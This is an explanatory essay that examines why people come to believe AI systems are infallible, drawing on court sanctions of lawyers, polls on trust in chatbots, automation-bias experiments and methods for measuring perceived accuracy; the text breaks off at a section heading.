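# Why people believe AI systems are infallible, and how to test the explanations

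## What does it mean to believe that an AI system is infallible?

An infallibility belief about an AI system is the belief that its answers are always, or nearly always, correct. What someone believes about a system's accuracy is separate from what they do with its answers, so the two need separate terms. In experiments with automatic equipment in the 1990s, people followed a machine that they themselves rated as rather fallible. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluently on almost any subject, but some of what they write is false; people call the invented parts hallucinations. Many users act on such answers without checking them, and onlookers tend to conclude that these users think the machine cannot be wrong. That may be true in a given case, but acting on an unchecked answer is not enough to show it.

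Stephen Aarons, a defense lawyer in Santa Fe, was appealing a client's murder conviction. He gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript of the trial, along with other case materials, and used the summary in his brief. The brief contained police testimony that nobody had given and witnesses who did not exist. In September 2026 New Mexico's Supreme Court held him in contempt and fined him $5,000. According to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*, Aarons told the justices he had presumed that ChatGPT would generate "a bulletproof summary". That sounds like a belief in infallibility, but he later told reporters only that he had not understood the degree to which AI could hallucinate, so he may have known that it sometimes did.

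At least four states of mind would have produced the same brief:

- "It is always right."
- "It is probably right," with some chance of error that he was prepared to live with.
- "It knows better than I do," which a lawyer new to a case might well think of a program that has just processed the whole transcript.
- "Checking is not worth my time," given how long the transcript of a murder trial can be.

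Believing that an AI system "knows better than I do" is a comparison, and it doesn't require believing that the system is infallible. Someone who thinks the system is right 60% of the time and they are right 40% of the time has enough reason to follow it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes the decision to rely on a model as depending on how likely people think the model and they themselves are to be correct, and on what they stand to gain or lose. People may also rely on a system without weighing any of this. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) distinguishes operators who misjudge the value of an automated aid from those who do not notice that they could have done the job another way.

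Other lawyers who filed invented material have given very different accounts of how it happened. 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* collects explanations from court records. A lawyer in New York said he had no idea that AI tools could fabricate cases. One in Indiana had three days to file, gave the drafting to a paralegal and did not review the draft carefully. One in Washington, DC, had never had a problem with the research tool and ignored its warning to check the citations. One in Texas did not use AI himself, but his law clerk did so without his knowledge. He read her draft without checking the cases in it, so his beliefs about AI can hardly have caused the error. The lawyers made these excuses to judges who could punish them, and probably overstated their ignorance and bad luck. Still, the filings look much alike, and nobody could tell from them what each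 lawyer believed.

### Perceived accuracy and overtrust

Perceived accuracy is the share of a system's answers that a person thinks are correct. Overtrust is the amount by which that figure exceeds the truth:

overtrust = perceived accuracy − actual accuracy on the task in question

Suppose a lawyer thinks a chatbot is right 95% of the time. If it is right 96% of the time when it explains common legal terms, her overtrust on that task is −1 percentage point, and her belief is sound. If it is right 70% of the time when it finds precedents, the same belief gives an overtrust of 25 points. Showing overtrust therefore requires both the person's estimate and the system's score, measured for the same task and the same version of the system.

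Overtrust can also occur without an infallibility belief, and vice versa. Someone who thinks a system is right 60% of the time when the true figure is 40% overtrusts it by 20 percentage points without thinking it is nearly perfect, while someone who thinks a pocket calculator practically never gets a sum wrong holds a reasonable infallibility belief.

A person can also hold different opinions of AI in general, of one system, and of one answer. One of the New Mexico justices asked Aarons whether he ever watched the news, since AI hallucinations in legal filings are reported so often. Her question was about AI in general. A lawyer could know all those stories, which mostly concern made-up citations, and still believe he could safely rely on an AI summary of a document he had supplied himself. A survey question about "AI" would not measure that belief.

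The gap between the levels grows with the number of answers. If a lawyer thinks each of the twenty citations in a brief is 95% likely to be genuine, she has decent grounds for accepting any one of them. But if the errors are independent, the chance that all twenty are genuine is 0.95^20, or about 36%. She can therefore accept each citation individually and still expect the brief to contain at least one that isn't genuine.

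The British Post Office affair comes closer to a case of people believing that a particular system is infallible. A faulty accounting system, which did not involve AI, led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, the people who run local branches, for embezzlement. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, attribute this partly to a myth of "infallible systems". They write that despite substantial evidence of errors, the people using the system's figures preferred to believe that hundreds of postmasters had turned to theft and fraud. People who think a system cannot fail would be expected to dismiss such evidence, but so would an organization that does not want to admit a mistake, and a researcher whom Kahn and colleagues quote blames "the gross failure of management".

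### Trust, reliance and overreliance

Trust is a state of mind, which Ibrahim and colleagues describe as a willingness to be vulnerable based on positive expectations of what another will do. Reliance means acting on a system's answer, whether or not one believes it is accurate, and overreliance means acting on answers that are wrong. Trust makes reliance more likely, but people also rely on a system to save time, reduce their workload or find out what it can do.

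In 2016 Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, tested the company's Autopilot driving system and reported in an email that he had driven past his exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls. He added that he knew this was "not a recommended use". He had plainly grown comfortable with the system, and he didn't keep watching the road even though he knew he was supposed to.

Some definitions of overreliance are broader. Ibrahim and colleagues include handing a task to a system when one should not have, and they add that overreliance emerges from misaligned trust or expectations. If misaligned trust or expectations are part of the definition, nobody can overrely on a system whose accuracy they judge correctly. That would settle by definition whether people follow wrong answers for other reasons, a question the narrow definition leaves open for experiments.

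### Automation bias and its two kinds of error

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice and discount evidence against it. Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and Kathleen Mosier, who worked at NASA's Ames Research Center, named it in the 1990s while studying cockpits, where computers had taken over more and more of the monitoring. They distinguished two kinds of error. A commission error happens when someone follows automated advice without verifying it, or despite information that contradicts it. An omission error happens when someone misses a problem because the system failed to flag it. Aarons made a commission error with his brief. If he had asked a chatbot to list the weak points in a contract and overlooked one that was missing from the list, he would have made an omission error.

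In *Automation*, a report to NASA from the late 1990s, Skitka measured both. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft, keeping a target centered with a joystick while they watched a set of gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended which button to press. Skitka told these students that the aid could miss events or give faulty advice, but that the gauges and the map were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, each of which the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of them, and almost a quarter followed all six.

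These students did not think the aid was infallible. They put its reliability at about 81 or 82%, when the true figure was 94%, so they underestimated it by about 12 points. Three of the forty described it as 100% reliable but then estimated how often it had failed, which suggests that people who tell a researcher a machine is always right may not mean it literally. The students filled in the questionnaire only after the session, so they may have rated the aid more highly during the task. The joystick also took up most of their attention, and nothing was really at stake. The aid did improve their performance. On the 88 events where it worked properly, students who had it responded correctly to about 83, compared with 72 for those without it, and their overall score was also higher.

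Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, describe a case outside the laboratory in which the automated navigation of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned. The crew made an omission error by not intervening, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Lee and See pair this case with that of paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of using them.

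Parasuraman and Riley supplied the terms for this contrast in 1997. Misuse is overreliance on automation, while disuse is neglecting it, often after too many false alarms. They also described abuse, which is when designers and managers automate a job without regard for the effect on the people who remain in it. A campaign to make people trust machines less can push them from misuse into disuse.

Later research linked automation bias to complacency, which is poor monitoring of a system that usually works. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, found that complacency appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. It affects both experts and novices, and simple practice does not eliminate it. Operators can become complacent without being mistaken about how accurate the machine is.

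"Automation bias" describes a pattern of behavior and leaves its cause open, so saying that Aarons showed automation bias doesn't explain why he acted as he did. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) still gives two different reasons why people follow wrong automated advice: they overlook the signs of an error, or they regard the system as superior to their own judgment.

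### The candidate causes

Researchers and commentators have proposed at least seven explanations for why people accept what AI systems tell them. Each would require its own remedy.

| Candidate cause | How it would work | What would help, if this were the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Expectations about machines | People arrive with a picture of automation as near-perfect (the perfect automation schema), or with a rule of thumb that machines are more accurate and objective than people (the machine heuristic). | Correcting the expectation before first use |
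| Hype | Advertising, news and company statements claim more than a system can do, and people believe them. | More accurate public claims |
| Humanlike design | People attribute thought or feeling to a system that converses like a person (anthropomorphism), and with it competence. | A plainer, less personal manner |
| Deference to technical authority | People assume that the source knows more than they do and do not weigh the answer. | Giving users the means and the standing to question it |
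| Fluent, fast and confident answers | People take polish for correctness. | Wording that shows how uncertain an answer is |
| Runs of correct answers | Repeated success teaches people to stop looking for errors. | Practice on examples that include failures |
| The cost of checking | People have doubts, but checking takes more effort than it seems to be worth. | Quicker ways to check, or higher stakes for not checking |

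The lawyers' excuses suggest that a remedy may work for one cause of error but not another. A clear warning might have helped the New York lawyer, who did not know that AI tools could invent cases. The Washington lawyer had a warning and ignored it. The Indiana lawyer, by his own account, mainly needed more than three days. Kahn and colleagues make a similar point about whole organizations. For automation bias caused by the user, they recommend standards for what users must understand; for bias caused by the technical design, consistent interfaces; and for bias caused by the organization, regular review of the rules for using the system.

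A remedy that sounds sensible may not work. In a further experiment, Skitka had 144 students fly the simulator, alone or in pairs. She told one group that they could verify the aid's instructions and another that they must. A third group learned about commission and omission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" on the screen with every instruction. The students who had learned about the errors followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions on average, against 3.84 for those told they could verify. Those told they must verify followed 3.31, which was not a statistically reliable improvement. Neither the on-screen prompt nor a second crew member made a detectable difference, and none of the measures, including the training, reduced omission errors.

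## How many people hold the belief, and how can it be measured?

Few people say outright that AI is always right. Verasight's *How people are using AI while trust lags* (2026) reports an April 2025 poll that asked 1,000 American adults how much of the time they thought they could trust AI "to provide correct information". Only 2.6% answered "always", and another 6.4% "just about always". A further 28.6% chose "most of the time", 50.8% "some of the time" and 11.6% "none of the time". If the top two answers both count as an infallibility belief, about 9% of adults held one. The 2.6% is only about 26 people, so a handful of careless or joking answers could distort the figure.

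People seem more willing to say "always" about some other sources. In Britain, 19% of adults told the communications regulator Ofcom that they always trust mainstream news to be accurate. The comparison is loose because the country and the question are different.

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a similar result from a survey of 1,397 American adults, reached in March 2026 by dialing random telephone numbers. Asked how much of the time they could trust information generated by AI, 3% said almost all of the time, 18% most of the time, 49% only some of the time and 27% hardly ever. There was no "always" option, so the 3% presumably includes anyone who would have chosen it. When Quinnipiac University (2025) asked the same question eleven months earlier, the figures were 4%, 18%, 51% and 24%. Trust did not grow between the two surveys, so growing trust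 can hardly explain why the share of adults who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51% over the same period.

All these figures include people who don't use AI. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that about half of American adults never use a chatbot, and most of them gave possible inaccuracy as one of their reasons. Believers are therefore probably more common among users than among all adults. In Verasight's poll, 38.9% of adults said they did not use AI. Even if everyone who answered "always" or "just about always" used AI, they would make up only about 15% of users, and those who answered "always" only about 4%.

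Frequent users rate AI more highly than occasional users do. For *Users of social media and AI chatbots for health information* (2026), Pew Research Center surveyed 5,111 American adults. Of those who get health information from chatbots, 18% called it highly accurate and 23% called it not too accurate or not at all accurate. Among those who do so often, 45% called the information highly accurate, compared with 13% of those who do so less often. The frequent users are 7% of adults, so those who called the information highly accurate are about 3% of all adults. "Highly accurate" is also a weaker claim than "always right", and 65% of people who get health information from doctors and other health care providers called that information highly accurate too.

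*Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) surveyed 2,002 adults in Britain and found the same pattern. People who used chatbots at least weekly had 3.27 to 4.54 times the odds of trusting information from chatbots, depending on the topic. These people may have come to trust chatbots through good experiences, or they may have used chatbots more because they already trusted them. Frequent users may also ask the kinds of questions that chatbots answer well, in which case their higher opinion could be accurate. A survey taken at one point in time can't distinguish between these explanations.

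It is harder to tell how many children hold the belief. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) asked 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17 whether AI can tell true things from false ones. Only 35% said that it cannot, and only 10% were definite about it. The other 65% don't all believe that AI is infallible, because some said they didn't know, and a child can think that AI can tell true from false but sometimes gets it wrong. Of the children surveyed, 51% said their school or a teacher had talked to them about how to judge whether information from AI is accurate.

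So only a minority of people literally believe that AI is infallible, but failing to check its work is common. Times Higher Education's *Most students report AI errors but only half often check content* (2026) describes a survey by King's College London in which the vast majority of students had found problems in AI-generated work, yet fewer than half said they regularly checked it. The causes may differ between the few who answer "always" and the many who know that AI makes mistakes but accept its answers anyway, so any theory of why people believe AI is infallible has to specify which group it explains.

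### How wording changes the answer

Naming a topic is the wording change with the clearest effect. Enock and Margetts asked each person about two topics chosen at random from six, offering the same four answers each time, from "not at all" to "very much". The share who trusted chatbots "very much" was 24.4% for information about climate change, 18.0% for health and 9.7% for personal relationships. The share who trusted them at least "somewhat" was 70.8% for public services but 37.6% for relationships. Because topics were assigned at random, differences between the respondents are unlikely to explain gaps that large. Someone asked about AI in general either averages over such topics or, more likely, answers about whichever one comes to mind.

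The overall levels in that survey are less reliable than the gaps. Enock and Margetts recruited through Prolific, a website whose members take part in online research, and 93% of their respondents had used a chatbot. They cite a 2026 Ipsos survey that put the figure for the British public at 58%.

Replacing "accurate" with another favorable word can also change the result. In Pew Research Center's health survey, 48% of users called chatbot information highly convenient, while 18% called it highly accurate. A later Pew report, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, found that 47% of users considered the information extremely or very helpful. In a Gallup poll that PBS reported, about a third of recent users trusted the accuracy of AI health information at least somewhat, 34% distrusted it, and the rest did neither. The three surveys defined users differently,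 so wording may not explain all of the difference. Still, a journalist could use a reputable poll to support a claim that 18%, a third or nearly half of users think well of chatbots' health information.

"Trust" can also refer to something other than accuracy. *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026) describes how the polling company Morning Consult asks people whether they trust particular AI brands "to do the right thing". Someone who thinks ChatGPT is extremely accurate but its maker is unscrupulous could answer no. In The Center Square's *Poll*, 57% of American voters had little or no trust in AI to provide "accurate and unbiased information". Someone who thinks AI is accurate but politically slanted has no good way to answer that question.

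The word "AI" is vague too. When Gottfried and colleagues asked Americans which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI, about three in ten mentioned chatbots, while about one in ten mentioned robots and science fiction, including *The Terminator*. A low rating for "AI" may be a poor measure of what people think of the chatbot they use every day. Morning Consult's questions name products but don't ask about accuracy, so they don't measure this either. A pollster could cheaply test whether the wording matters by asking a random half of a sample how often "AI" is correct and the other half how often "ChatGPT" is.

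### Four ways to measure the belief

| Measure | Example | What it gives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement scale | "AI systems rarely make mistakes," rated from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" | A general attitude, useful for comparing people | Researchers cannot compare the rating with a system's actual accuracy |
| Numerical estimate | "Out of 100 answers like these, how many are correct?" | Perceived accuracy, and overtrust once the researcher has scored the answers | A careless or insincere estimate costs nothing |
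| Rewarded estimate | The same question, with pay that depends on how good the estimate is | Perceived accuracy, with a reason to be honest | The researcher must know the correct answers |
| Conduct | Whether the person switches to wrong advice or opens the source | Reliance and overreliance | Many different beliefs can lead to the same act |

Agreement scales are quick, and researchers use them to measure both the perfect automation schema and the machine heuristic. But two people might both agree that AI rarely makes mistakes even though one means an error in every ten answers and the other means an error in every thousand.

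A numerical estimate avoids this. Because Skitka asked her students for percentages, she could show that they underrated their automated aid, which she could not have learned from an agreement scale. But estimates near 100% are hard to interpret. "99%" and "99.9%" sound almost alike, yet a person who says "99%" expects ten times as many errors. Asking how many answers in 1,000 would be wrong makes the difference clear. People may also say "50%" when they mean that they have no idea, or give a low number because doubting AI sounds sophisticated.

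### How a rewarded estimate works

Paying people for good estimates gives them a reason to report what they really think, but the payment rule has to be right. Suppose a chatbot has answered a set of tax questions and the researcher knows which answers are correct. A participant states the probability, *r*, that an answer drawn at random from the set is correct. The researcher then draws one and pays according to a quadratic scoring rule:

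- if the answer is correct, $10 × [1 − (1 − *r*)²]
- if the answer is wrong, $10 × [1 − *r*²]

Say the participant privately believes that 80% of the answers are correct. Her expected pay depends on what she reports:

| She reports | Pay if the answer is correct | Pay if it is wrong | Expected pay, given her belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $8.40 | $6.40 | $8.00 |
| 80% | $9.60 | $3.60 | $8.40 |
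| 100% | $10.00 | $0.00 | $8.00 |

She does best by reporting 80%. The same holds for any belief, because if she believes the probability is *p*, her expected pay works out as

$10 × [1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*r* − *p*)²]

Her report affects only the last term, a penalty that is zero when *r* equals *p* and grows with the square of the difference between them.

A simpler payment rule can reward people for exaggerating their confidence. If the researcher paid $10 × *r* for a correct answer and $10 × (1 − *r*) for a wrong one, the same participant would expect $6.80 from reporting 80% and $8.00 from reporting 100%. Anyone who thought the chatbot was right more than half the time would expect to earn the most by reporting 100%, so the experiment would greatly overestimate how many people believe it is infallible.

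The quadratic rule does little to discourage people from rounding up to 100%. Someone who believes that 97% of the answers are correct but reports 100% loses $10 × 0.03², or less than one cent. A better way to find literal believers is to ask how likely a batch of 100 answers is to contain no errors. Someone who thinks the system is always right should say 100%, while someone who thinks it is right 97% of the time should say about 5%, if the errors are independent, since 0.97^100 is about 0.05. Reporting 100% would then cost the second person about $9 in expected pay.

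Attitudes to risk can also distort the result. A report of 50% pays $7.50 whatever happens, so cautious people may shift their reports toward 50%. Paying in chances to win a fixed prize instead of in dollars avoids this, at least in theory. Payment may also make people think harder about accuracy than they usually would. The method works only when there is a known correct answer. A pollster could not pay people for correctly estimating how often "AI" is right, because AI in general has no single accuracy rate.

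### Measuring what people do

People's behavior is the most direct evidence of overreliance, but measuring it takes some care. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies of whether people follow an AI system's correct advice and reject its wrong advice. Twenty of them split each decision into steps, usually by having participants answer alone, see the system's advice and then give a final answer.

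The initial answer matters because a person can agree with wrong advice without being influenced by it. Suppose a system gives someone wrong advice on five questions, and her final answer matches it on four. Counting matches alone would put her overreliance at 80%, but she had already given the same wrong answer to one of the five questions before seeing the advice. She had answered the other four correctly, and she switched to the wrong advice on three of them. The advice can explain only those three errors, so her switching rate is three out of the four questions she first got right, or 75%.

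Most of these studies also asked participants for ratings, such as how much they trusted the system. Raees and Papangelis argue that trust ratings cannot replace measures of behavior, since people may trust a system mainly because it agrees with them.

Checking is another kind of conduct, and researchers can record it directly by logging whether a participant opens a source or repeats a calculation. Surveys rely on self-reports. In a British survey by the National Literacy Trust (2025), 42.8% of young people said they checked AI outputs because these could be wrong, while 25.1% said they just copied them. The true rate of checking is probably lower, because young people know that adults want them to check. Even people with doubts may not check, because it can be hard. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), only 20% of Americans said it was easy to verify whether AI-generated information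 is accurate.

Conversely, people can accept that an AI is more accurate than a human and still not want to rely on it alone. Quinnipiac University asked Americans to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. 3% would want to rely on the AI alone, 14% preferred a human alone, and 81% wanted both. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, took this as a sign of how little people trust AI. Wanting both could equally be good sense, since a less accurate reader may still catch some errors that the more accurate one misses.

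An experiment can connect the two kinds of evidence by collecting both from the same person about the same answer. Before deciding whether to check the answer, the participant estimates the chance that it is correct, with a reward for accuracy. If she says 99% and accepts the answer without checking, her belief may well explain her decision. If she says 60% and still accepts it when she could have checked, something other than a belief in infallibility must explain her decision.

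## Do people expect machines to be right before they have seen them work?

If people believe an AI system is infallible because of what they expect of machines in general, they should believe it before they use the system. In the late 1990s Mary Dzindolet, a psychologist at Cameron University in Oklahoma, and her colleagues asked students to predict how many errors a helper would make on a task with 200 photographs. The students would see each photograph, which showed terrain at an army base called Fort Sill, for about three quarters of a second and say whether there was a soldier in it. Half of them would get help from a computer program that scanned each photograph for telltale contrasts, and the other half would see the previous participant's answers. The instructions said that the helper was not perfect. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) reports that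 on average the students expected about 14 errors from the program (93% accuracy) and 46 from the previous participant (77% accuracy).

The students had not yet seen the program work, so their forecast is good evidence that people start out expecting automation to perform well. It is weaker evidence that they believe automation is infallible. An average of 93% could include some students who expected perfection and others who expected far less, and the warning probably discouraged anyone from forecasting no errors.

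High expectations did not guarantee reliance either. In related experiments, students gave their own answer to each photograph before they saw the program's. Afterwards they chose whether to earn cafeteria coupons for their own correct answers or for the program's on ten randomly chosen photographs. Among students who had just learned that the program had done far better than they had, 81% chose their own answers. Some said they trusted the program less than themselves, and others felt they ought to earn the coupons by their own work. Dzindolet and colleagues call the favorable forecast a "bias toward automation", which is different from automation bias.

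### The perfect automation schema

The perfect automation schema combines this high expectation with a harsh reaction to failure. In this account, people expect machines to work perfectly but know that other people make mistakes, so a single error damages a machine's reputation more than a person's. Someone whose pocket calculator shows that 7 × 8 is 54 will throw it away, but will assume that a colleague who gives the same answer was tired. Psychologists use the term "all-or-none thinking" for the belief that a machine either works or is broken.

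If people believe AI is infallible because they expect machines to be right, that belief would be strong at first but easily broken by seeing errors. It could explain why a new user accepts whatever a chatbot writes, but not easily why some students in the King's College London survey had found problems in AI-generated work and still did not regularly check it.

*Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* (Huber, Lee and colleagues, 2015) introduced the first questionnaire to measure the schema. Later papers cite it under the name of Stephanie Merritt, another of its authors. In two studies, people answered questions about their expectations and their all-or-none thinking, worked with an imperfect automated aid, and reported how much they trusted it. People who scored high on all-or-none thinking lost more trust after the aid made errors, but people with high expectations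 did not. The two scores were only weakly related, and Huber and colleagues concluded that high expectations and all-or-none thinking might be better treated as separate traits, with all-or-none thinking as the better measure of the schema.

That is awkward for the theory, which says that people react badly to errors *because* they expected perfection. But the questionnaire itself may be partly to blame. Gibson, Capiola and colleagues point out that it has shown poor internal consistency, which means that people's answers to questions about the same trait did not hang together well. Random error of this kind makes two traits look less related than they are:

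observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of scale A × reliability of scale B)

If the true correlation were 0.5 and each scale had a reliability of 0.5 (where 1 means no random error), researchers would observe a correlation of only 0.25.

Gibson and colleagues therefore wrote new questions and tested them in two studies. The updated scale was acceptably reliable, but it was no better than the old one at predicting whether people found a system trustworthy, intended to rely on it or endorsed its use. If random error had been the old scale's main problem, a more reliable scale should have predicted these outcomes better. It seems more likely that the schema is only a limited predictor of whom or what a person will trust, however well researchers measure it.

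### The machine heuristic

S. Shyam Sundar, a communication researcher at Penn State, proposed the machine heuristic in 2008 as part of a theory of how people judge what they find online. In his account, when a reader notices a cue that a machine is the source, such as a byline that names an algorithm, the cue brings to mind a stereotype, for example that machines are objective. The reader then applies the stereotype to the article without examining it. Someone who misses the cue or doesn't hold the stereotype should judge the article as they would any other.

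The heuristic is a comparison, like the belief that a system "knows better than I do", so someone can hold it without thinking that machines are infallible.

*Machine heuristic* (Yang and Sundar, 2024) presents a scale for measuring how strongly someone holds this heuristic. The researchers first asked 270 people to describe machines in their own words. They then wrote questions based on the answers, gave them to 448 other people, and looked for groups of questions that people answered alike. A third survey, of 411 people, confirmed the grouping. The final scale has seven questions that measure the overall strength of the heuristic, together with six kinds of description that contribute to it: expert, efficient, fair, complex, rigid and superfluous. Only "expert" comes close to accuracy, and "rigid" and "superfluous" are unfavorable. Like other agreement scales, this one does not measure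 perceived accuracy.

If a machine label alone makes people expect accuracy, they should rate identical text more highly when they think a machine wrote it. Journalism experiments that change only the stated author have not settled whether they do. Waddell (2025) reports in *The effects of AI attribution source priming and story topic* that some found people preferred automated authors, some found they preferred human ones, and some found hardly any difference.

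One reason may be that people also hold unflattering stereotypes of machines. *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?* distinguishes a positive machine heuristic, that machines are more accurate and precise than people, from a negative one, that machines cannot make nuanced, subjective judgments. In an experiment with 291 American adults, Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When an AI Says It Is False*, attributed fact-checks of social media posts to either an AI or a person. Trust depended on how strongly the fact-check triggered the positive heuristic. But people who assumed the AI was objective and accurate also distrusted it for lacking human judgment, and according to Penn State the two reactions offset each other. In a study of 480 people, *Fact-Checking Misinformation in the Age of AI*, Zhang, Fang and Pan (2026) also found that fact-checks by an AI evoked the machine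 heuristic more strongly than fact-checks by a person, but that people thought the AI's were of lower quality.

People who endorse the machine heuristic, agreeing that machines are accurate, may simply be more inclined to believe what they read, whether it comes from a machine or a person. In *Normalizing AI*, Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026) showed 233 people a short tweet labelled as coming from either a human journalist or an AI news bot. People who endorsed the heuristic rated the tweet as more accurate, but the label made no significant difference across the whole sample. The label did make a difference among people who endorsed the heuristic strongly, as the theory predicts, but the researchers looked for this only after seeing the main results, so the finding needs to be replicated.

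### Seven experiments with identical behavior

People's judgments of tweets and fact-checks can depend partly on taste. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven preregistered experiments using tasks in which the researchers could control everything the machine and the person did.

In the first, 113 people did a visual task in which two patches of black and white noise appeared side by side, one of them hiding a faint striped pattern. They then watched a "robot" and "another participant" do the same task, and rated from 0 to 100 how confident each seemed in every choice. The same statistical model, based on earlier participants' performance, produced the choices and response times of both. On average, people rated the robot's confidence at 54.2 and the person's at 45.7.

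The next three experiments each changed one or two things. Experiment 2 gave both agents the fast, regular timing of a machine, and Experiment 3 replaced the drawing of a robot with the words "computer algorithm". In Experiment 4, the agents decided which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. The machine had an advantage in all three experiments, but a much smaller one on the general knowledge task in Experiment 4.

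| Experiment | People | Task and label | Confidence attributed to the machine | Confidence attributed to the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 113 | Finding a faint pattern; "robot" | 54.2 | 45.7 |
| 2 | 109 | The same, with machine-like timing; "robot" | 64.2 | 52.1 |
| 3 | 56 | The same, with machine-like timing; "computer algorithm" | 56.8 | 48.0 |
| 4 | 59 | Comparing the populations of two countries; "computer algorithm" | 63.2 | 59.1 |
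| 6 | 60 | Naming the emotion on a face; "computer algorithm" | 69.9 | 70.3 |

The gap in Experiment 1 was widest at the start and narrowed as people watched, which is what one would expect if it came from beliefs they already held, though it did not disappear.

To measure behavior, Experiment 5 had 52 people do the visual task, see advice from an algorithm or another participant, and then decide whether to change their answer. They changed it more often when the advice came from the algorithm, but the size of the difference is unclear because the reported figures conflict. Colombatto and Fleming report that people switched in 29.5% of disagreements overall, but their averages for the two advisers appear to be log-odds, which would put both rates above 60%.

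Experiment 6 used a more subjective task, judging which of six emotions a face was showing, and the overall gap disappeared because two opposite gaps cancelled out. People who watched the algorithm first attributed more confidence to the person (73.2 against 68.9), while people who watched the person first attributed more to the algorithm (71.0 against 67.4). Afterwards, participants said some of the other people's choices had surprised them. Seeing a human misread a face may have been enough to make the algorithm look better.

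In Experiment 7, Colombatto and Fleming led people to expect one algorithm to be more accurate than another. Fifty-seven people watched two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%, with feedback after each choice. In a second phase, both were right 65% of the time and the feedback stopped. People still attributed more confidence to the algorithm that had done better in the first phase (58.9 versus 55.1). Believing that an algorithm is accurate can therefore cause people to attribute more confidence to it. The experiment does not show that people have such a belief before they see an algorithm work, because these participants learned it from the algorithms' records.

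The size of that effect also suggests that beliefs about accuracy only partly explain why people attribute more confidence to AI. A difference of 25 points in earlier accuracy raised attributed confidence by less than 4 points, while the words "computer algorithm" alone raised it by almost 9 in Experiment 3. If attributed confidence rose in proportion to believed accuracy, people would have had to think the algorithm nearly 60 points more accurate than the person, which seems unlikely. The comparison is rough, because people in Experiment 7 may have noticed during the second phase that the two algorithms were now equally good. But Colombatto and Fleming also suspect that people generally tend to see AI as confident, whatever they think of its accuracy.

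People may expect machines to be decisive without expecting them to be always right. English, Denison and Friedman (2022), in *Expectations of how machines use individuating information and base-rates*, described a court case in which a bus had killed a woman's dog and the only evidence against the bus company was suggestive, such as a witness who was right 85% of the time. On a seven-point scale, people rated the likelihood of a conviction at 5.30 if the judge was a computer, 4.61 if the judge was human, and 4.36 if they imagined deciding the case themselves.

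People can think a machine is confident but wrong, so a participant who rates a robot's confidence at 54 doesn't necessarily think it gets 54% of its answers right. Colombatto and Fleming came closest to measuring perceived accuracy with a question at the end about how well each agent had done. In the first five experiments, people thought the machine had done better, although it had not. This is good evidence that they were biased in the machine's favor, but not that they believed it was infallible. The machine's average confidence ratings in the table range from 54 to 70 out of 100, and people in Experiment 1 were watching for errors and lowered their ratings when an agent chose wrongly.

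The participants in the first five experiments may also have had little experience with chatbots. Colombatto and Fleming registered those experiments between December 2022 and April 2023, when ChatGPT was at most a few months old. People who have since used chatbots every day may expect something different from machines.

### Who does worse with AI advice?

People who think well of AI might expect more from an AI than from a human, even if the average person expects little more. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) asked 295 people to judge whether each of 80 faces was real or synthetic. Each face came with a prediction, which the researchers attributed to an AI for some participants and to humans for others. The predictions were right exactly half of the time, no better than guessing.

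The label had no overall effect. People were right about 66% of the time with "AI" guidance and 67% with "human" guidance. They agreed with 17.9 of the 40 wrong predictions when these were labeled as AI and 16.7 when they were labeled as human. The two groups did not differ reliably in how often they agreed with the guidance overall.

Both groups agreed far more often with correct predictions, about 30 out of 40, than with wrong ones. Pearson and colleagues take this as a sign that people used the guidance strategically, but people who ignored it would show a similar gap. Someone who got 67% of the faces right without the guidance would agree with about 27 of the correct predictions and 13 of the wrong ones by coincidence. The guidance seems to have increased agreement with correct and wrong predictions by about the same amount, roughly four faces in forty.

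After the task, participants filled in a questionnaire about AI. Those with more favorable attitudes were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones, but only in the group that thought its guidance came from an AI. A prior expectation that AI is right would produce this pattern, because people who think well of AI would be more likely to follow bad advice when they believe it comes from an AI.

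This result calls for caution for several reasons. It came from the part of the questionnaire about negative attitudes, with statements such as "I find Artificial Intelligence sinister". Agreeing with positive statements made no difference, so the people who did worse are better described as unworried by AI than as enthusiastic about it. Pearson and colleagues also do not report a test of whether the relationship differed between the two groups, and a relationship can be statistically significant in one group but not in another even when its true size is the same in both. Because people answered the questionnaire last, their experience with the guidance could have shaped their attitudes.

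### When people trust the human more

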